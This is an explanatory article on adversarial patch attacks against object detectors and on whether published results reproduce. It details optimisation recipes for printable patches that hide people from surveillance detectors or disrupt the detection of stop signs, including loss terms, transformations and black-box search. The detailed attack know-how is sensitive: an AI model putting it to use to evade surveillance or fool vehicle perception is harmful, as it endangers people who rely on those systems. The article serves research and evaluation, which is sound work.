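# Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors and the Reproducibility of Their Reported Results

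## Object detectors, adversarial patches and three ways to check a result

An object detector is a program, nowadays a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score and a label such as "person" or "car". Surveillance systems use detectors to find people, and self-driving cars use them to find pedestrians and road signs. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make such a network fail. The attacker may change the pixels inside that region as much as they like, so the patch is usually easy to see. Attackers can paste it into a digital image, or print it and carry it into the scene.

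Since 2018, researchers have reported patches that hide people, stop signs or everything in view from object detectors, often with high success rates. Other teams have had mixed results reproducing these effects. To judge these disagreements, readers need to know how a detector turns pixels into bounding boxes and exactly what the second team repeated.

### From a street photo to a list of boxes

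*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced what became the standard two-stage, or region-proposal, detector, which first proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classifies and refines each one. For example, its input might be a street photo, 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, showing a pedestrian on the kerb, a parked car and a stop sign. The detector's backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the photo into a coarse grid of feature vectors, one for every 16 pixels in each direction, or roughly 60 by 40 positions. A small network called the region proposal network slides over this grid and places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position (three sizes, each in a square, a wide and a tall shape). For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and four numbers that shift and resize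 the anchor to fit the object.

That makes about 20,000 candidates. Tall anchors over the pedestrian get high scores, while anchors over bare asphalt get low ones. With the VGG-16 backbone, each score depends on a square of the photo about 228 pixels across, so the pixels around a small box affect its score as well as the pixels inside it.

Most of the candidates are near-copies of one another, so the detector thins them out with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best remaining box. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If one of them shifts sideways by a third of its width, the IoU falls to 0.5. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 proposals,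 and in their main tests they passed at most 300 of those to the second stage.

*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) had already described that second stage. For each proposal, the stage takes the matching rectangle of the feature grid, pools it to a fixed size (7 by 7 with VGG-16) and runs it through further layers. These layers output a probability for each object class and for "background", as well as a refined box for each object class. For the region around the pedestrian, they might output "person" with probability 0.95 and four numbers that tighten the box to fit her from head to shoes.

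A single-stage detector skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes in one pass. YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues presented in *You Only Look Once* (2015), resizes the photo to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains the pedestrian's centre is responsible for detecting her. Every cell predicts two boxes, 98 in all, and a confidence for each box, which is YOLO's form of objectness. Training pushes this confidence towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. The cell also predicts class probabilities on the assumption that it holds an object. The final score is the box's confidence multiplied by the class probability, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with 0.9 for "person" scores 0.72. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a later version, YOLOv2, with doctored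 stop signs in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLOv2 has 361 cells with five boxes each, and every box has its own class probabilities.

Both kinds of detector end by discarding boxes that score below a confidence threshold and using non-maximum suppression to remove duplicates among the rest (in Faster R-CNN, separately for each class). The user sets the threshold. Eykholt and colleagues give 0.25 as the default for YOLOv2 and report using 0.1 in their own experiments.

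To hide an object, an attacker has to push its confidence score below the detector's threshold. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 no longer reports the pedestrian if her score drops from 0.72 to 0.24. Non-maximum suppression makes the attack harder because it deletes the best box's neighbours only while the best box is present. If the attacker suppresses only that box, a neighbour takes its place.

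The detection transformer DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues described in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), still uses a convolutional backbone to produce a feature grid, but a transformer then processes the grid with self-attention, which lets every position draw on every other. A fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, each yield one box with a class or the output "no object". Training matches predictions to true objects one to one, so a duplicate counts as an error, and DETR needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. Self-attention also allows a patch in one corner of the image to directly influence the detection of an object in the opposite corner. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) exploited this by placing a patch near the top left of the image, optimised to make the detector miss objects elsewhere.

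*Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that DETR's descendants now get the best results on the major detection benchmarks, and that attacks built for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to them. The best-known patches of 2018 and 2019 targeted the convolutional detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work against current transformer detectors, even if those rates can be reproduced on the original detectors.

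### The original patch, and why it failed on detectors

The earliest adversarial examples typically changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the limit on the size of the change and restricted the area instead. Their targets were image classifiers, networks that give a whole image a single label. They looked for the patch that solves

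$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ onto an image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. Because the average runs over many images and placements, one patch can work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

In the paper's main demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also compared patches trained on the classifier under attack with a patch trained on four classifiers and tested on a fifth, and with an ordinary picture of a toaster. The ordinary picture, which served as a control, did much worse than the patches. In later work the control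 is more often a grey, blank or random square of the same size in the same position. Without a control, researchers can't tell whether a patch works because it is adversarial or because it covers part of the scene.

The team attributed their success to the fact that a classifier must give each image a single label, which it bases on the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected the same patch to have little effect on a detector, which would label the patch a toaster and still detect the other objects in the picture.

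*DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) pasted the toaster patch into a photo and ran Faster R-CNN on it. The detector still found and labelled the objects correctly. The paper attributes this to the roughly 20,000 regions that Faster R-CNN generates, far more than such a patch can attack. That figure is somewhat inflated because it counts anchors, and only a few hundred proposals normally reach the classifying stage, but the argument works just as well with 300. In a classifier, "toaster" and "banana" compete for one label, whereas a detector computes separate class probabilities for each region, so a high toaster score in the patch's region does not lower the banana score in the banana's region.

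An illustrated example is weak evidence for a general rule, but *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), also concludes that classifier patches usually fail on detectors, and for the same reason. Liu and colleagues then trained a patch against the detector's own box and class predictions, in an attack known as DPatch.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

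"Fooling a detector" can mean at least four things, and papers use different names for them.

- The attacker may want to hide one object. The person who carries the patch vanishes from the output while the car behind them stays. Eykholt and colleagues call this a disappearance attack, *DisPatch* (2025) a hiding attack; the latter credits Thys and colleagues with the printable patch that conceals people.
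- The attacker may want to suppress every detection in the image, including objects far from the patch. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, set out to do this.
- The attacker may want to change a label, so that the detector still draws a box around the stop sign but reports some other class.
- The attacker may want to create a false object. Stickers on a wall produce a stop sign that is not there. The usual names are creation attack and appearing attack.

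An attack that achieves one of these goals may fail at another. For example, a patch can make the detector draw a dozen false boxes on it while the pedestrian next to it is still detected correctly. Some attacks combine goals. The targeted form of DPatch aims to make the detector report the patch as a chosen object, such as a television, and report nothing else.

A patch worn on the chest hides part of its target, so any opaque square there would cause some loss of detection, which makes the control patch essential. A patch beside the objects leaves them fully visible, so if it makes the detector miss them, it must be acting through the network's use of context rather than by occlusion. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) makes the same distinction between attacks that overlap their targets and DPatch, which was placed in the top left corner of the image to avoid them. The detector may also draw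 boxes on a patch beside the objects, which could distort the score, so *Give Me Your Attention* left out any box with more than half its area on the patch.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's parameters and gradients and can optimise the patch directly against it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but the term covers two different situations. In one, the attacker can query the target and see its scores, as in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026). In the other, the attacker optimises a patch on a detector they own and hopes that it transfers, which means that it also works on a model or dataset it was not optimised for. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes this setup, with full knowledge of one person detector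 during optimisation and unknown detectors at test time. Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack because of its transfer, although they trained it with gradients from Faster R-CNN and YOLO.

A patch can be much less effective against a detector it wasn't optimised on. Eykholt and colleagues optimised a stop-sign poster on YOLOv2. In outdoor tests, the poster defeated YOLOv2 in 72.5% of video frames and Faster R-CNN in 40.2%.

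Finally, a patch may exist only as pixels that software pastes into an image, or as a printed object in front of a camera. Pasting gives the attacker exact control over colour, size and sharpness. A patch that is printed and filmed loses that control and may stop working entirely. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports patches that disrupted detection when pasted into aerial images. But when a printed one, four feet square, was fixed to the roof of a Jeep and filmed from a drone, the researchers found no frame in which it worked as intended. Some experiments fall in between. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* shows its patches on a flat screen in front of the camera, which makes the test easier to repeat than one with printed cloth.

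### The scores that papers report

A detection normally counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that it finds. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photos, Carion and colleagues use "AP" for a figure that also combines several IoU thresholds, so two papers can use "AP" for different quantities.

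Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets or frames in which the attack counts as successful, and each paper defines success for itself. Eykholt and colleagues counted video frames in which the detector found no stop sign. *APRICOT* (2019), which measured false detections on printed patches, counted a "fooling event" when a predicted box overlapped the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. The threshold was low because detectors often predict many small boxes on a patch.

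Both kinds of score depend on settings that have nothing to do with the patch. Lee and Kolter measured the same YOLOv3 with no patch in view and got 55.4% mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. An attack paper that used different thresholds for its "before" and "after" figures could therefore report a drop of several points even if the patch had no effect.

### Reimplementation, reuse and common conditions

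Suppose a second team does not get the first team's number. What follows from that depends on what they did.

In a reimplementation, an independent team rewrites or reruns the attack method and trains a new patch, as Lee and Kolter did with DPatch before they proposed their own attack. If the new patch fails, that is evidence that the published description, as the second team understood it, does not reliably lead to the published result. The original patch may still have worked, because a patch is the product of a long optimisation that starts from random pixels, and a different learning rate, a different release of the detector or a bug can spoil it. The evidence is stronger when the second team has tried several random starts and settings, and stronger still when they first get close to the original figure under the original conditions and then change one thing. Lee and Kolter tried several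 random starts and settings, and reported that their first DPatch results were mostly consistent with the published ones, though they used a newer version of YOLO and a different dataset. For the next test, they held the pixels to valid colour values and also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness. Their disagreement with DPatch deserves more weight than a bare report that the code did not work, but it does not isolate a single cause because they changed several things at once.

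To reuse a published patch, a second team tests the original image without retraining it. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues made adversarial stop signs to fool road-sign classifiers. In an early case of reuse, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the original photos and videos of those signs. Both detected the doctored signs about as well as real ones. Because the footage was the same, a bad printer or a different camera could not explain the result. Lu and colleagues attributed it to the set-up, because the classifiers had received close crops of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, while a detector must locate the sign at any size, with a box that never fits exactly.

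Lu and colleagues showed that those particular signs did not defeat those two detectors. Their experiment could not show whether a sign optimised against a detector would, and they said explicitly that they were not claiming detectors were immune. The following year Eykholt and colleagues, a team that included the makers of the first signs, optimised new ones against YOLOv2 and reported success. Likewise, if a reused patch fails on a newer detector, the old image does not transfer, but the same method might still produce a working patch for the new model. When a team reprints the image, its printer, paper or lighting could also have caused the failure.

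A common-condition test runs several published attacks on the same images, detectors, patch sizes and metrics. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests defences this way, against both hiding and appearing attacks. If an attack ranked first in its own paper but ranks near the bottom of such a test, its lead probably depended on the original conditions, such as a larger patch, an easier dataset or weaker rivals. The original number may still be accurate for those conditions. The choice of shared conditions can also be unfair to an attack. For example, a patch designed to sit beside objects will score poorly if the test places every patch on a person's chest.

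A table can list many attacks without being a test of this kind. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* lists earlier methods' figures from their original papers beside results for its own method under its own protocol, and labels the table accordingly. Differences between rows in such a table reflect the detector, dataset, patch size and definition of success as well as the strength of the attacks.

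## How a patch is optimised: rendering, random transformations and printability

To reimplement an attack, a team has to rebuild the loop that produced the patch. The loop resembles neural network training, except that it updates the patch's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. Published attacks share most of the steps but use different settings.

### The training loop

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a patch to hide people from YOLOv2, and many later attacks build on their procedure. The steps below follow that procedure and add a clipping step that Lee and Kolter describe.

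1. Fill the patch with random colour values between 0 and 1. Some teams start from plain grey.
2. Run the detector on the unaltered training photos and store the boxes it draws around people.
3. Take a batch of photos. For each person, copy the patch, rotate it by up to 20 degrees either way, change its size, brightness and contrast at random, add some noise, and paste it at the centre of the person's box.
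4. Run the frozen detector on the doctored photos and compute a loss. Thys and colleagues got their best results with the highest objectness score in the image, plus two penalties on the patch's colours.
5. Work backwards from the loss to the patch. The result is a gradient, which gives, for every pixel and colour channel, how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
6. Move the patch's values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of it.
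7. Repeat with the next batch, many times over the whole dataset.

The fifth step works only if every operation between the patch and the loss, including resizing and rotation, has a usable derivative. Suppose the loop shrinks the patch so that four patch pixels average into one image pixel, then brightens it by a factor of 1.2. Each patch pixel contributes 1.2 × ¼ = 0.3 of its value to the image pixel, so it receives 0.3 times that pixel's gradient.

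This procedure is still in use. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) places a patch at the centre of each person, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%. It uses the same loop against detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and changes only the loss term that measures whether the model still detects the person. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) also freezes the detector, varies the patch's scale, rotation and viewpoint, and uses objectness as the loss.

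### Averaging over photos and transformations

The random changes in the third step come from a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for classifiers. Adversarial images optimised for a single exact view often stop working after a slight change of angle. With EOT, the attacker chooses a range of transformations and optimises for the average result over all of them. Lee and Kolter's version for detectors looks for the patch

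$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\,\big]$$

$\delta$ is the patch, $x$ is a photo from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the list of its true boxes and labels. The transformation $t$ comes from the chosen range $\mathcal{T}$, and $A$ again pastes the transformed patch into the photo. The detector $h_\theta$ has fixed weights $\theta$. $J$ is the detector's training loss, which is high when its output is wrong. Lee and Kolter therefore use gradient ascent to raise $J$, while Thys and colleagues use gradient descent to lower their loss, which is an objectness score.

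The loop estimates this average by drawing new photos and transformations at every step, because the average can't be computed exactly. Lee and Kolter tilted the patch by up to 5 degrees and rotated it in the image plane by up to 10 degrees. They scaled it to between 80 and 120 pixels a side in a 416-pixel image, multiplied its brightness by 0.4 to 1.6, and placed it anywhere in the photo. One run took 300,000 iterations, and they kept the best of five runs from different random starts.

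Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images, altering each so that a classifier would assign it a randomly chosen wrong class. The classifier assigned that class in an average of 96.4% of 1,000 random transformations per image. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with optimised surfaces. The turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos, and the baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. They found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. A patch's pixels can already change without limit, so a patch that has to work under more transformations will tend to be less effective or need more area.

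Averaging over photos also explains why one patch can work on many images. The gradient from a single photo includes some changes that help only with that street or that person's coat. Over thousands of photos, those changes largely cancel out, while changes that help in most photos add up. But such a patch has to be bigger. Brown and colleagues pointed out that theirs needed much more area than an attack tailored to one image, and cited work in which changing a single pixel of a 32 by 32 image, 0.1% of the area, was usually enough to fool a classifier. The comparison is loose, because any wrong label counted as a success for the one-pixel attack, whereas the patch had to produce a chosen one.

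### One pixel through an update

Lee and Kolter change the patch by the rule

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta J)\big)$$

where $\nabla_\delta J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch, $\alpha$ is the step size, and "sign" replaces each gradient value with +1 or −1. Every value moves by the same amount, however large or small its gradient.

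If a pixel has a red value of 0.94, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is +0.002, the update first gives 1.04, because it uses only the gradient's sign. No screen or printer can show a red brighter than 1, so clipping reduces the value to 1.00, a change of 0.06 instead of 0.1. If the next photo gives a gradient of −0.5, the value falls to 0.90. Without clipping it would have fallen only to 0.94, and repeated positive gradients could have raised it to 2 or 5, which correspond to no real colour. Lee and Kolter found that DPatch had left this step out, which affects how far readers can trust its published scores.

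The real updates also included some momentum from earlier updates, which this example ignores. The step size shrank from 0.1 to about 0.005 during training. An 8-bit image stores colour in increments of about 0.004, so the last updates changed each value by roughly one increment.

### Smoothness and printable colours

If the loss contains nothing but the detector's score, the result may be a patch of fine, garish noise that a printer cannot reproduce and a camera cannot resolve. Thys and colleagues therefore minimised a sum of three terms:

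$$L = \lambda_{nps} L_{nps} + \lambda_{tv} L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the objectness score, and the two $\lambda$s are weights set by experiment. The other two terms come from *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, which describes an attack on face recognition using printed spectacle frames.

The total variation term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

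$$L_{tv} = \sum_{r,c}\sqrt{v_{r,c}^2 + h_{r,c}^2}$$

where $v_{r,c}$ is the difference in value between the patch pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ and the pixel below it, and $h_{r,c}$ is the difference between the same pixel and the one to its right. If a pixel has the value 0.5, the one below it 0.9 and the one to its right 0.8, the differences are 0.4 and 0.3 and the pixel adds 0.5 to the sum. A pixel in an area of uniform colour adds nothing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up the absolute differences instead, which would give 0.7 for the same pixel. It also sets a lower bound of 0.1 on the term. Two papers that report the same smoothness weight may therefore be applying different amounts of smoothing.

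The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot produce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p_{patch}\in P}\;\min_{c_{print}\in C}\,|p_{patch}-c_{print}|$$

Here $P$ is the set of pixels in the patch, and $C$ is a list of colours that the printer can produce. The score is the sum, over all pixels, of the distance from the pixel's colour to the nearest colour in $C$. A saturated green that the printer would render as a duller one therefore adds a lot to the score.

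Researchers disagree about whether the non-printability score is useful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, objected that its weight is hard to choose and that its formula is not smooth, which makes optimisation harder. They printed a palette of 960 colours on a shirt, fitted a quadratic function from each digital colour to its printed counterpart, and applied that function during optimisation so that the detector always received the patch in its predicted printed colours. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) keeps the score mainly as a printability constraint and does not claim that it strengthens the attack.

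*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* measured YOLOv2's average precision on people with different patches pasted onto them, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. It was 24.97% with a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues, and 44.60% with a patch made by the same method without the non-printability score. This 20-point gap could well come from a difference between two training runs or two implementations rather than from the score, because printing plays no part in a test on pasted patches and removing a constraint should give the optimiser more freedom. If so, results can vary widely between reruns of the same recipe.

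The same paper also trained its own patches with and without the smoothness term and found a negligible difference on digital images. The argument for using both terms therefore depends mainly on how the patches perform after printing.

### Position, size, starting pixels and training photos

*Suppress with a Patch*, which attacked YOLOv3 in 2022, provides the clearest test of a single setting, the patch's position during training. It used 10,000 photos from COCO to train a patch intended to suppress every detection in a photo. Its success rate is the share of objects that disappear when the patch replaces a plain white square in the same position, so objects that the patch merely covers do not count.

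A patch trained at the centre of the image had a 95% success rate when tested at exactly that spot, but moving it by even one pixel cut the rate to around 18%. Two other training methods varied the patch's position, either within a window that started at the centre and grew during training or at random across the whole image. For both methods, using one position per batch was also compared with using a separate position for each photo.

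| Placement during training | One position per batch | Positions varied within the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the centre | 18.2% | not applicable |
| Window growing from the centre | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random | 72.1% | 73.5% |

The team also trained ten patches with identical settings but different random seeds, and their success rates differed by up to 3.75 percentage points. The gap of more than 50 points between fixed and random placement is far too large for seed variation to explain. The advantage of random placement over the growing window is about the size of the seed effect, and the gain from varying positions within a batch is smaller, so either could be due to chance. Random placement added little training time, taking 36 hours rather than 31.

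The paper doesn't explain why a shift of one pixel weakens the patch so much. One plausible reason is that YOLOv3 shrinks the image in regular strides, so a patch that never moves during training can come to depend on how its pixels line up with those strides. Patches worn by people are less affected. Thys and colleagues always pasted theirs at the centre of the person, but people stand in different parts of different photos, so the patch still landed on many different pixels. Their patch was sensitive to its position on the body instead, and when it failed on test photos, it was usually off-centre.

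*Suppress with a Patch* reports that printed patches trained only with changes of position made no object vanish. With random rotation, size and colour changes added to the training, the average success rate was 56.1% for random placement and 35.8% for the growing window. The paper gives these figures in its account of the real-world tests but does not make clear whether they come from COCO photos or from a camera. The drop from about 70% may therefore result from training for more transformations, from printing, or from both.

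Larger patches suppressed more objects in this study, but the evidence is thin because the team tested only eight photos under ideal conditions. Patches under 60 pixels a side, about 2% of the area of a 416-pixel image, never suppressed more than half of the objects. At 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the area, the suppression rate passed 90%, and still larger patches added little. For a patch that someone wears, the size relative to the person matters more. *DAP* (2023), an attack on person detectors, scales every pasted copy to the person's bounding box, so a small figure in the background gets a small patch with little room for detail.

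The starting pixels seem to matter least. *Suppress with a Patch* compared black, white and grey patches with two kinds of random noise and found that none was clearly best, although patches that started as noise from a normal distribution converged faster.

Thys and colleagues trained their patch on the Inria dataset of full-length pedestrians rather than on COCO, where a lone hand can count as a person, which leaves no consistent place for a patch. Their training loop takes its boxes from the detector's output, so it can use any footage without human labels. They suggested that attackers could train on video from the scene they want to enter, and presumed that this would work better than a general dataset, but did not test it.

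### Cloth that folds

Rotation and scaling describe a stiff board well, but a T-shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. Xu and colleagues added a transformation called a thin-plate spline, which bends an image smoothly so that a set of control points lands in new positions. It moves the pixel at position $\mathbf{p}=(\phi,\psi)$ by

$$\Delta(\mathbf{p}) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U\big(\lVert\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i-\mathbf{p}\rVert\big), \qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

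The first three terms shift, stretch and tilt the whole patch, and the sum bends it. In the sum, $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$ is the position of control point $i$, and $c_i$ sets how strongly that point contributes to the bending. One such equation gives the horizontal movement and a second gives the vertical.

To get realistic values, the team printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people walking in it, and tracked up to 128 corners of the pattern from frame to frame. Each pair of frames gave one real deformation to use in the loop. On held-out videos with the pattern added digitally, the attack succeeded against YOLOv2 in 74% of frames, compared with 48% when they trained without the spline. Against Faster R-CNN the figures were 61% and 34%. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes. The comparison isolates the effect of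 the spline well, but the test videos came from the same four scenes as the training videos, so the absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in new scenes.

*DAP* uses a substitute that needs no filming. It picks a random point on the patch and a random direction, then moves pixels in that direction by up to 5 pixels, with slightly less movement for pixels further from the line through that point. On a patch 100 pixels square, a pixel 50 pixels from the line still moves 87.5% as far as a pixel on the line. A single "crease" is therefore closer to a gentle bend than to a sharp fold, though the loop applies several at once.

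*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) replaces flat pasting with a 3D renderer. It traces rays from the camera into a model of a truck trailer, keeps the points on surfaces that the camera can see at a reasonable angle, and renders the patch at one of those points. The attack targets a classifier that estimates how full the trailer is, but the same placement step could also be used against a detector.

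### Patches from an image generator

Patches optimised pixel by pixel tend to be conspicuous. To make a patch look more like an ordinary picture, some teams use the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to turn a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic image. The optimisation loop sends the gradient back through the frozen generator and changes the latent vector instead of the pixels. Vectors near zero give the most realistic pictures, so the attacker also limits the vector's length.

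*DAP* tested this approach against YOLOv3 with length limits of 1, 50 and 100, where 1 is the strictest. Without random transformations, mean average precision was 52.8%, 47.6% and 49.7% respectively. With noise, rotation and creases, it was 55.2%, 52.1% and 51.8%. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. The paper concludes that the attacker must trade realism for strength, and that a generator offers too small a range of images to satisfy many transformations at once. The change from 1 to 50 fits that conclusion, but going from 50 to 100 made the attack slightly stronger with all the transformations and slightly weaker with none, so the evidence for a steady trade-off is limited. *DAP* also reports that some generator-based runs failed to converge, which is a problem for anyone trying to repeat such results.

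These tests motivated the paper's own method, which goes back to changing pixels directly. It adds a term that grows with the average difference between the patch and a chosen harmless picture, so the patch stays close to that picture while it attacks the detector.

### Superpixels that survive rescaling

When a patch shrinks, in software or because the wearer walks away from the camera, neighbouring pixels blend together. A fine checkerboard of black and white becomes uniform grey and loses whatever effect it had on the detector. Larger blocks of colour survive, so *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* forces the patch to consist of such blocks, called superpixels.

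At every training step, the SLIC algorithm groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, and gives each pixel the average colour of its group. The detector receives only this simplified version of the patch. During backpropagation, each pixel receives the average gradient of its group, so the whole group changes colour together. The paper's derivation treats the groups as fixed within a step, but SLIC regroups the pixels at the next step, so the borders between groups can still move during training.

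The attack did not work well with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels, and adding more beyond that number brought no further gain. The team's two proposed patches, with 4,000 and 3,600 superpixels, cut YOLOv2's average precision on the Inria test photos to 22.23% and 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the patch made with Thys and colleagues' method and 92.23% for random noise. Clustering a patch only after training gave 30.64%, so the clustering has to happen during training.

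The lead over the older method is less certain than it appears. The team trained patches with many different superpixel counts and three compactness settings, with and without the smoothness term. If they picked the two winning patches by score, some of the lead comes from choosing the best of many attempts. The first patch's lead of under three points could also be due to random seeds.

### Searching without gradients

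An attacker who can only send images to a detector and read the scores has no gradient to follow. PatchBandit, the method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, estimates a direction by trial and error. It adds random noise to the patch several times, queries the detector with each noisy version, and records how far the confidence of the top class falls. It then updates the patch $\theta$ by

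$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tilde{r}_i\,\epsilon_i\Big)$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the $i$-th of $M$ noise patterns, $\tilde{r}_i$ is the fall in confidence it caused, rescaled so that the average is zero, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips the result to valid colours. Noise that hurt the detector more than average pulls the patch towards itself, and noise that hurt it less pushes the patch away.

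PatchBandit also searches for a position. It keeps a running estimate of which kinds of location work best, based on features such as the distance to the nearest object, and sometimes tries locations where that estimate is uncertain. When progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. It produces a patch for one photo, whereas the white-box loop produces a single patch for all photos, so their success rates are not comparable.

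An attempt succeeds if the confidence of the top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. By that rule, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against the transformer detector YOLOS. A variant without the location features did slightly better against YOLOv5, at 78.9%, which suggests that those features contribute little against that detector.

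Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives a median of 49 queries for the YOLOv5 result, while its results table gives 1,079. For Faster R-CNN, the table lists a confidence drop of 0.075, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% success rate when success requires a drop of 0.25. Even 1,079 queries is far fewer than the roughly 110,000 that the paper cites for *Patch of Invisibility*, an earlier black-box attack that searched a GAN's latent space. But that attack produced a single patch for use on many images, so its queries would be spread over all of them.

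## What the attack suppresses in each kind of detector

The training loop is much the same for every detector, apart from one term in the loss. That term reduces the detector's output to a single number, which the patch is trained to lower or raise. Detectors output several numbers for every candidate box, and attacks differ in which ones they use and how many boxes they include. Two teams that both attack Faster R-CNN may therefore be optimising quite different quantities.

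### Objectness, class score or their product

An attacker who wants to hide people from YOLOv2 can push down each candidate box's objectness score $o$, its probability $c$ for "person", or the product of the two, which the detector compares with its threshold. Thys and colleagues trained patches with all three losses:

$$L_{obj}=\max_j\, o_j \qquad L_{cls}=\max_j\, c_j \qquad L_{obj\text{-}cls}=\max_j\, o_j c_j$$

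where $j$ runs over all the candidate boxes in the image. They then pasted each patch onto the people in the Inria test photos, with the same random changes as in training, and ran YOLOv2 again. They used the detector's own output on the clean photos as the true boxes, so the score without a patch is 100% by construction. For recall, they set the confidence threshold at 0.4, a reasonable working point for the clean photos, and treated every person found as an alarm that a surveillance system would raise.

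| Patch | Recall at threshold 0.4 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 94.02% |
| Minimises class score | 77.58% | 82.08% |
| Minimises objectness × class score | 39.31% | 42.8% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% | 25.53% |

The noise patch, used as the control, lowered recall by 13 points just by covering part of each person. Minimising the class score lowered recall by fewer than 10 additional points, while minimising objectness lowered it by an additional 61.

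Thys and colleagues found that lowering the class score tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One of their patches, trained to lower the product of the class and objectness scores, ended up resembling a teddy bear, and "teddy bear" seemed to override "person" in the detector's output. They argue that such a patch will transfer less well to detectors trained on data without teddy bears. A patch trained to lower only the objectness score depends less on any one class.

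Minimising objectness alone worked better than minimising the product, which is surprising because YOLOv2 uses the product to decide whether to report a person. The gradient may explain this. When the product is minimised, the gradient on the objectness score is proportional to $c$, so once the optimiser has lowered the "person" score to 0.1, objectness gets a tenth of the gradient it would get if minimised alone. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is 13 points of recall and patches trained with nearly the same recipe can differ by that much. The weak result for the class score alone is harder to attribute to chance, because it is 38 points worse than the result for the product.

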